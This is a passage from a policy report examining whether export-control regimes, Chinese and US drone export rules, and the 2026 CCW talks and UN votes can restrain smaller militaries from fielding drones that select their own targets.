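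Public opinion can restrain a government only if that government has some reason to heed it. The rulers of Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and Sudan all came to power through military coups. The survey also did not measure whether any government acts on what its citizens think about autonomous weapons.

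## Whether export controls can hold autonomous weapons back

Governments that face little pressure from voters or courts still depend on foreign suppliers for most of their drones. Export controls, the licensing rules that limit what those suppliers may sell, could therefore restrain these governments. But exporting countries designed these controls for physical goods that officials can measure, such as aircraft, engines and sensors, while target selection is mostly software.

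### Three agreements and their members

The United States and six other countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its partners apply common guidelines through their own laws and tell one another about the sales they refuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

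The Wassenaar Arrangement has done similar work since 1996 for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members meet in Vienna every year and agree by consensus on two lists of items that should need an export licence. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the arrangement has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement, and each government decides how to apply the lists.

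Only the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is legally binding. Its members must assess whether the arms they export could contribute to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and must refuse a sale if that risk is overriding.

| Agreement | Members | Drone suppliers that belong | Drone suppliers that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | United States, Turkey, Russia | China, Israel, Iran |
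| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | United States, Turkey, Russia | China, Israel, Iran |
| Arms Trade Treaty | more than 110 | China | United States, Turkey, Russia, Israel, Iran |

Some nonmembers partly follow the rules. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, China has agreed to apply the missile guidelines while its membership application is under review, and Israel adheres to them informally. But no export control agreement includes both Turkey and China, the two largest sellers of armed drones. And because Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia could veto adding autonomous targeting to its control list.

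### Which drones the missile regime covers

The missile regime sorts drones by range and payload. Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and partners should export them only on "rare occasions". Category II includes any other drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, which governments have more freedom to approve for export. Drones with a shorter range are generally outside the regime, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The table applies these thresholds to five drones, using approximate public specifications.

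| Drone | Range | Payload | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic FPV drone | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | Outside the regime |
| Lancet loitering munition | 40–70 km | 3–5 kg | Outside the regime |
| Shahed | over 1,000 km | about 50 kg | Category II |
| Bayraktar TB2 | well over 300 km | about 150 kg | Category II |
| Akinci | well over 300 km | about 1,500 kg | Category I |

The regime is therefore strictest about large aircraft that crews normally fly, and it doesn't cover the small drones to which armies add guidance modules. That makes sense given its purpose, since a drone with a two-kilogram charge cannot deliver a nuclear warhead. But cheap drones owe their military value to mass production and frequent software updates, as DroneXL (2026) points out, and limits on range and payload don't restrict either. The regime also defines range as how far a drone can physically fly, regardless of how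 far its radio link reaches. Software that lets a drone attack without a link can therefore extend its useful range without moving it into a stricter category.

Even Category I restrictions have not kept large drones away from poor states. Turkey, a partner in the regime, has sold the Akinci to Ethiopia and Mali. The Congressional Research Service does not list Turkey among the exporters of Category I drones, so Turkey may not classify the Akinci as Category I.

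The Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List covers drones designed for military use whatever their size, so a company in a member state normally needs a licence to export a finished first-person-view (FPV) attack drone. But a racing drone, a camera and a small computer may need no licence, and the buyer can turn them into a weapon after they arrive.

### Autonomy on the control lists

No international regime appears to control autonomy in target selection as such. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, finds that years of debate about autonomous targeting have produced no convention or clear norm that translates into an export-control obligation. iPRAW, a panel of scientists, had found the same gap in *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), noting that no export rule addressed software as the source of a weapon's autonomy.

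Existing rules can still cover some targeting software. Under Wassenaar's standards, software needs a licence if a list names it or if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. A program trained to find tanks for one particular loitering munition would probably need a licence. An open-source program that recognises vehicles, which a buyer could retrain at home, probably would not, because software in the public domain is generally exempt.

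Governments may also require licences for unlisted software that a buyer wants for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. That could stop a sale to Libya, but Ethiopia, Mali and Nigeria are under no such embargo.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of commercial AI models, argues that governments could not restrict the hardware or software in AI systems without hampering ordinary computing, because neither is distinctive to AI. AI systems are distinguished by the data they learn from. Brockmann also sees some promise in controlling that data, because many arms makers collect and label their own, which makes it easier to show that the resulting model is military. Ukraine's archive of combat footage would be a clear example of military training data. But a company can send a trained model abroad as a file, and officials might need digital forensics to prove that it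 did.

Some national export rules cover autonomy, though usually in steering. The US Munitions List, which covers military items that need a State Department licence to export, includes control systems that let uncrewed vessels navigate "without human intervention", according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. It also includes "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems" for aircraft, according to vLex's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. Entries closer to targeting cover firearms with automatic tracking or firing and swarms of armed drones that coordinate their targets. But an American company already needs a licence to export any armed drone, and no entry seems to direct officials to refuse a licence because a drone selects its own targets.

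A member of the Arms Trade Treaty might also refuse to export a drone that cannot recognise surrender, on the grounds that the risk of war crimes is too great. Another member could approve the same drone, because governments have not agreed how much human control the laws of war require. Brockmann suggests that governments start by declaring which uses of AI should trigger export controls, and gives fully autonomous weapons as an example.

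### Washington relaxes its rules

American export policy has loosened since 2020. In July of that year, the first Trump administration began treating some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This lifted the strictest limits on the Predator and the Reaper, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, and President Biden kept the change.

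On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes a US official who said the policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

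The Commerce Department then relaxed its rules for commercial drones in January 2026 and again on 13 August. The August rule raised the flight time that triggers national-security controls from thirty minutes to three hours, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). Drones with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems remain under tighter control regardless of flight time, because a buyer could detach the equipment and use it elsewhere.

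The August rule also tightened one control. It added some drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight to the restrictions on military buyers in Myanmar, Cambodia, Iraq and a few other countries, according to the law firm WSGR. Mali and Nigeria are not among the countries named, so their armies can probably buy many of these drones without an American licence.

None of these changes appears to add a requirement for human control. They may have little direct effect on it, because crews normally choose the targets of large drones like the Reaper. The changes matter more as evidence of what happens when one supplier refuses to sell. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese armed drones while the United States limited its own exports, and supporters of looser rules then cited foreign competition as a reason to sell. The August rule relaxed controls partly because buyers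 could already get similar products elsewhere, according to another law firm, Steptoe.

### Beijing controls more of the parts

China has more influence over cheap drones because it makes so many of them. The Chinese company DJI has held over two-thirds of the global drone market in recent years, according to AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026).

China restricted exports of high-performance drones and some components in September 2023. Russian traders soon reported shortages, according to Charter97's *China Has Cut Off Drone Supplies To Russia*. In July 2024 China announced controls on certain infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors, as Fortune (2024) reported. China also barred exporters from selling even unlisted drones if they learn that the buyer plans to use them for a prohibited purpose, such as a military one. These measures may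 have slowed Russia, but they did not stop it from mass-producing attack drones such as the Molniya.

China last revised its drone export controls on 19 October 2026, and the changes took effect on 18 November. Exporters now need a licence for autopilots specially designed for drones, some drone engines and some complete drones, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The list also covers technology for autonomous flight and jam-resistant satellite navigation, and exporters must name the end user, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). None of the published accounts mentions target selection. By early December the rules had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to show any effect.

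For complete drones, the main Chinese threshold is also three hours of flight beyond the operator's sight. Drones that fly for thirty minutes to three hours and stay stable in strong gusts qualify for a simpler procedure, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026). A typical FPV drone flies for less than thirty minutes, so these limits do not cover it, though its autopilot might still need a licence.

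Chen reports that the Chinese list also includes radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. An army short of pilots might want this equipment so that one person can supervise a dozen drones. Drones that search for targets on their own do not need it, so if licences are hard to get, unsupervised drones could become easier to assemble than supervised ones.

Beijing aimed several of its other 2026 measures at the United States. In June it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). On 5 August it ordered strict case-by-case review of controlled drone items bound for the United States. In *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains* (2026), McNabb expected slower deliveries rather than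 immediate shortages.

In June, China's customs service also began requiring exporters of drones and related items to declare whether their goods are subject to export controls and to supply extra technical details, according to MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026). Beijing could use that information to restrict parts for autonomous weapons, but its stated aims are national security and non-proliferation, and it has not announced a condition requiring human control.

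### A computer that sanctions did not stop

The Nvidia Jetson Orin, the small civilian computer in Russia's Molniya drones, costs several hundred dollars and is a test of whether sanctions can keep a component from a determined buyer. On 12 August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to The Insider, the module's markings gave a manufacturing date of March 2025, about three years after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

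Nvidia says it does not sell these modules in Russia. It acknowledges that third-party resellers offer them widely and says it cannot track where each device goes after the first sale. Nobody appears to have traced the route of the module in the missile. US officials cited by Reuters in 2024 said restricted electronics commonly reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. Ukrainian authorities estimated that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. A distributor can lawfully sell to a trading company, which sells to another, and the manufacturer may know only the first buyer.

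Nvidia could probably do more than its answer implies. For example, it could require distributors to keep records of their customers and cut off those whose modules turn up in Russian weapons. That would make smuggling slower and more expensive. But a module can work without connecting to Nvidia, so the company has little power over one that has already reached an arms factory.

A higher price for the guidance computer would not necessarily deter buyers. The illustrative $500 drone hits 15% of the time without guidance, at $3,333 per hit, and 60% of the time with it. With a $300 computer, each hit costs $1,333. If smuggling doubles the computer's price to $600, each hit costs $1,833. The computer would have to cost more than $1,500, five times its original price, before unguided drones cost less per hit.

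Most smaller militaries would also find it easier than Russia does to get such a computer. Few of them face comparable sanctions, so many could probably buy one from an ordinary distributor.

### Conditions, locks and support

A supplier that agrees to sell can still attach conditions. Under the missile regime's guidelines, a government exporting an item that could help deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons should first obtain assurances that the buyer will use it only for its stated purpose and will not modify, copy or resell it without consent. A drone contract could include a similar clause and treat any software that adds target selection as a modification requiring consent.

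Governments would struggle to check compliance. American officials monitor how foreign buyers use exported drones, and buyers of Category I models must consult Washington periodically. But an inspection may not show whether software chose the targets in an attack. iPRAW also warned that a seller cannot guarantee how much control people will exercise when they use the weapon.

End-use conditions would make it politically harder to drop human control, but they would not prevent it. They would work best on an army that needs to buy from the same supplier again. China's arms sales in Africa without human-rights conditions suggest that a buyer that objects to the terms before signing can approach a less demanding seller.

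A manufacturer could use locked software to keep a person in the decision to attack, rather than rely on the buyer's promise. It can build a drone's computer to run only programs that carry its digital signature, and then leave out any program that searches for targets. No seller is publicly known to use a lock this way. On a large drone, the lock could hold for years, because the cameras, flight computer and weapons work as one system and tampering might ground the aircraft. On an FPV drone, it would cause only a short delay, because a competent engineer could replace the whole computer for a few hundred dollars.

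iPRAW also floated a legal version of the lock for free software. Open-source licences could oblige people who use object-recognition programs to document what they do with them and to keep sufficient human oversight. iPRAW itself considered this difficult, and an army willing to ignore the laws of war is unlikely to fear a breach of licence.

Withdrawing support takes longer to work, but it can do more damage. A TB2 needs spare parts, compatible munitions and trained maintenance staff, so an army that lost its supplier would gradually lose its fleet. It could buy from another country, but it would have to retrain its crews and replace much of its equipment. Withdrawing support would have less effect on FPV drones, because soldiers replace broken ones instead of repairing them.

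Some Chinese civilian drone companies suspended business in conflict areas after the war in Ukraine began, according to Egypt Independent. DJI was one of them, but both armies kept flying its drones, which they got through resellers.

### Pressure on a few producers

Turkey and China together made about nine in ten of the armed-drone sales that CNAS counted. If both refused to sell large drones with autonomous targeting, most smaller militaries would have trouble finding a replacement soon. But neither country has shown any sign of wanting to refuse, and large drones need autonomous targeting the least.

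Suppliers are much more likely to block a sale if they decide jointly than if each decides alone. Suppose each of Ethiopia's four suppliers was 80% likely to refuse a request for target-selection software and decided independently. The chance that all four would refuse would be only about 41%, so Ethiopia would more likely than not find a seller. If the four decided together under a common rule, the chance that all would refuse would remain 80%.

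Coordination is harder for guidance modules, because dozens of companies can write the software and others can copy it. China could still make some parts scarce, since its October rules took effect in only thirty days. Such a restriction would also hurt farmers and surveyors who use the same autopilots and encourage other countries to start making them.

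## Whether international rules restrain the states likely to buy

Suppliers could jointly refuse sales only under a rule they all accepted. They would most likely write one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because the United States, Russia, China, Turkey, Israel and Ukraine all belong to it. The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

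### What the Geneva conference decided

The members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The members will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. Any member can block both the text and its legal form. The consensus rule made a weak compromise likely from the start, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

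Most members had wanted more. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 negotiating days in each of the two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

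The fullest account of the last night of the talks is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. On Friday afternoon diplomats were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight they replaced it with an ordinary protocol, then with a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions that would presumably take the form of a protocol. They then removed the presumption that it would be a protocol. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

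Dropping the prohibitions and leaving the legal form open matter more than changing "negotiate" to "elaborate", because opponents can now accept the process without accepting that it should produce any new limit. The change of verb may not matter much, since experts can draft a complete treaty under either word.

Russia set out its reasons in September, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the November meeting and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other participants carried on informally to get around its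 veto.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The proposal is consistent with its conduct at home, where it has its own detailed directive and resists limits set by anyone else.

European governments were divided. On 22 October France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. A month later France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico, which Stanciuc cites, that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria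 conceded in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Even a successful negotiation would produce rules slowly. Governments adopted the last CCW protocol, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, in November 2003, and it took effect three years later. If they adopted one on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and moved at the same speed, it would take effect at the end of 2031. An army that bought guidance modules in 2027 would have used them for about four years by then.

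### What negotiators took out of the draft

The new talks will start from a list of possible rules that the same expert group adopted on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent about fifteen hours removing safeguards from the list in a closed session, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. Austria's public remarks are consistent with this account. At the preparatory meeting the week after the experts adopted the list, Austria had already complained of deleted paragraphs and of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced at the last minute.

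The table compares the reported changes with earlier wording, mostly from the expert group's December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | A combination "operating together" that can do so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
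| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reportedly removed |
| Reliability | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" (before December 2025) | "Predictable" and "reliable" reportedly removed |
| Checking targets | A person assesses the legal obligations, including for target selection | A duty to verify targets found by AI reportedly removed |

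Some of these losses predate the September session. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the words on reliability had been cut. Mexico later welcomed the introduction of "predictability, explainability and traceability", according to a United Nations transcript, so negotiators seem to have restored part of the language before removing it again. The December draft also contained no explicit duty to verify each target. Either negotiators added one in 2026, or the Post was paraphrasing the broader duty to have a person assess the law.

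The change in word order affects the meaning, because "human" describes both judgement and control in "human judgement and control" but only judgment in "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the first version but accepted the second because the text makes clear elsewhere that people exercise the control. Turkey read the phrase more narrowly, saying that it creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control", according to another United Nations transcript. It also said that the list should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Turkey sells most of the large armed drones that smaller militaries buy, so its reading may matter more to them than Greece's.

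The new definition depends on what a system can do, as Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), and in that respect it is broad. Sensors and computers might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could feed a targeting decision. A drone with a search mode also seems to count, even if its owner never switches that mode on. Azerbaijan's Orbiter 1K could then qualify, although its operators reportedly choose the targets.

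The phrase about loss of life may narrow the definition again. A government could argue that a drone it bought to destroy parked vehicles is not a lethal system. The December draft had addressed that argument by stating that a weapon remained covered even if it could be used only to damage objects.

Several other parts of the December draft would have addressed problems that smaller militaries have. It said that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon or have it disable itself. It also said that they should restrict these weapons to military objects and review a weapon again after any change that significantly affects how it selects targets, including one made by a supplier's software update. But the draft mostly used "should", so a government could have endorsed all of it and still ignored much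 of it.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the September text "a monumental result" and said it still requires control and human judgment, and specifies how people exercise them. Russia, Britain and China welcomed it. The text is therefore a rough guide to what the main suppliers will accept, although they have accepted it only as a basis for discussion.

### What poorer states have asked for

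Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa asked for a binding treaty well before the Geneva conference. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states did so in the Belén Communiqué, agreed in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean community, CARICOM, issued its own declaration that September. In April 2024 members of the West African bloc ECOWAS followed with the Freetown Communiqué. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso had announced three months earlier that they were leaving the bloc, so the West African appeal is weakest in these three countries, whose military governments are using drones against large insurgencies.

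Individual ministers have made similar requests. In September 2026, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control". His call is notable because defence ministries usually have more to lose from such rules than foreign ministries.

The broadest show of support was a vote on 29 October 2026 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Governments voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Løvold, the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The CCW has 128 members, so at least 35 of the yes votes came from countries outside it.

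The resolution's wording was easy to support because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, although all four reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later.

Fewer states sign on as the commitment gets stronger. About 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty, according to a count Løvold cites. At the Geneva conference, campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed just over 70, including 66 CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Only 50 joined the October call for a strict mandate. Campaigners compiled most of these figures, and the counts overlap but measure different things. The growth in support over time is clearer, since only 42 states had joined a comparable statement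 in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

### Developing countries that have resisted

India is the most important developing country to have opposed the treaty campaign. In November 2023 it was one of five states that voted against the First Committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger. India argued that the CCW was the right forum, that a second process in New York would duplicate it, and that binding rules were premature. It has also warned against stigmatising a technology that has legitimate uses.

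India's security situation probably explains part of this. It develops its own drones and faces two armed rivals, China and Pakistan. Pakistan, the weaker neighbour, has called for a ban since 2013. The contrast fits the idea that a state likely to lose an arms race has more reason to want rules. But Pakistan also risks little by asking for a treaty that India and the big powers are expected to resist.

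Mali and Niger import their drones, so their votes are harder to explain by their own weapons programmes. Both had turned from France towards Russia by 2023, and their votes may have had more to do with Russia than with autonomy. If so, they did not fully follow Russia in 2026, when neither they nor India were among the five opponents, though any of them may have abstained or been absent.

### Eight buyers

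The table shows the CCW membership status of eight low- and middle-income buyers and some of their statements, actions and purchases. None of the eight voted against the October resolution, but Løvold names only the opponents, so each of the eight could have voted for it, abstained or been absent.

| State | CCW member | Record on human control | Some armed drones acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | No | Operators chose targets in 2020, according to manufacturers | TB2, Akinci, Israeli loitering munitions |
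| Bangladesh | Yes | Took part in the experts' drafting | TB2 |
| Ethiopia | No | Crews apparently choose targets | TB2, Akinci, Wing Loong, Mohajer-6 |
| Kenya | No | Co-hosted a 2024 summit on military AI | TB2 |
| Mali | Yes | Voted against the 2023 resolution | TB2, Akinci |
| Morocco | Yes | Endorsed a voluntary US-led declaration | TB2 |
| Nigeria | Signed, apparently never ratified | Defence minister supports binding rules | TB2, Chinese models |
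| Pakistan | Yes | Has called for a ban since 2013 | CH series, Wing Loong |

Nearly all the suppliers belong to the CCW, but half of these states, including several of the suppliers' customers, do not. Nigeria, whose minister asked for the rules, and Ethiopia, which has one of Africa's most varied drone fleets, are both outside it. Non-members can attend meetings as observers, but they cannot block a decision, and a new protocol would not bind them unless they joined.

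It is harder to establish whether any of the eight has a national human-control requirement, since such orders may be secret.

The eight states' positions on international rules show little connection to their purchases. Nigeria and Morocco favour some form of rule on autonomous weapons, while Mali voted against talks in 2023, yet all three have bought the Turkish TB2 drone. People normally choose the TB2's targets, so a government can buy dozens of them and still sincerely want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

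These purchases are therefore weak evidence of whether governments would keep their word. A better test will come when one of these armies can buy a drone that searches for its own targets, or receives that ability in an update. Azerbaijan has come closest, and in 2020 it appears to have kept operators in the loop even though no treaty required it.

### What a vote can predict

Two earlier treaties give a rough idea of how many states that vote for rules later accept them. In 2013 the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty with 154 votes in favour, and the treaty now has just over 110 members, a little more than 70% of that number. For the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, the share is about 60%. If the states that voted yes in October 2026 behaved similarly, a treaty on autonomous weapons would eventually have around 100 to 115 members.

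That estimate is probably generous. The earlier votes were on finished treaties, whereas the October vote was on starting talks about an instrument whose content was unknown. A country that helps start a treaty process may also not join the treaty. Kenya was one of the seven states that launched the Arms Trade Treaty process, and it had still not joined more than a decade after the vote.

UN votes predict behaviour in war even less well. The officer who decides whether to turn on a drone's search mode may be under attack, a pressure that a diplomat voting for human control in New York does not face. Governments also vote for reasons unrelated to drones, such as solidarity with their region or irritation with a great power.

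A yes vote can still have some effect. A government that has publicly demanded human control will be more embarrassed if investigators trace an autonomous attack on civilians to its army, and opposition politicians could quote its speeches. The effect depends on somebody proving that software chose the target, and on the government caring about embarrassment.

A vote would be weaker evidence of intent than a condition in a drone contract, or an order that names the officer who may authorise a search mode. Either of those would bind somebody who handles the weapon.

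### Voluntary declarations

Governments that do not want to wait for a treaty can join two sets of voluntary commitments. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Most were European countries or other American allies, including Turkey. Only a handful were in Africa, among them Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco.

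States that endorse the declaration agree to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train the people who operate them. They should also test the systems and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration resembles Directive 3000.09 in spirit, and neither requires a person to approve each strike. No one checks whether states comply, and those that don't face no penalty.

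A small ministry could still find such a list useful, because it is short and an officer could turn it into a national order without waiting for diplomats. But an endorsement can have little effect where rival authorities control the armed forces. The Libyan government that signed the declaration could not have enforced it in the east of the country, where contractors probably fly the drones.

The other route is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments supported a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, which Kenya co-hosted in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint makes people responsible for military uses of AI but leaves each government to decide what that involves. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, and the United States and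 China declined.

These routes have attracted fewer of the poorer states than the treaty campaign has, even though they demand less. One reason may be that the United States and a few other rich countries led them, while Brazil, Mexico and Panama helped write the treaty proposal. Poorer states may also see more benefit in a treaty because it would restrain stronger countries too, whereas a voluntary declaration lets those countries keep doing what they already do.

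### A treaty without the objectors

States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could also take a text to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later.

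Løvold argues that serious supporters of a treaty now have to work outside the CCW. Russia has called that move counterproductive, and Britain and China also want to keep the work in the CCW. The treaty's supporters accepted the new two-year mandate, so many may prefer to wait for its result in 2028 before starting a rival process. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, but it has not announced that it will leave the talks.

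The first states to join a treaty would probably be the seven behind the October proposal, much of Latin America and the Caribbean, and some West African governments, possibly including Nigeria. France and Germany might not join, since neither insisted on a purely binding text in November. Pakistan, like India, has not joined the mine treaty, and it would be unlikely to accept limits on autonomous weapons that India refused.

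Such a treaty would do little to restrict supply at first. The United States, China and Turkey made all 69 armed-drone sales that CNAS counted from 2018 to 2023, and none of them seems likely to join a treaty written without the states that oppose it. Israel and Russia voted against even starting talks.

A treaty could have more effect on the buyers that joined. Treaties of this kind usually oblige members to pass national laws, so a member would have to write down which decisions about an attack a person must make. An army that has never had a human-control requirement would then have a standard for its officers to teach, a text for its lawyers to cite, and a reason for its procurement officials to ask suppliers what their drones can do.

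Smaller states may be more willing to accept that obligation if their neighbours accept it too. ECOWAS members could, for example, agree on common limits for autonomous weapons without asking Russia or the United States. Such an agreement would not help a government fighting a rebel group, because the rebels would not have signed it. But few of these governments expect to fight an army that has autonomous weapons soon, so they would give up little by agreeing.

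Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that autonomous weapons are likely to proliferate during the two years of talks because some are easy to buy or build. A state that has used autonomous drones in a war before a treaty is agreed, whether inside the CCW or outside it, will probably ask for an exception.
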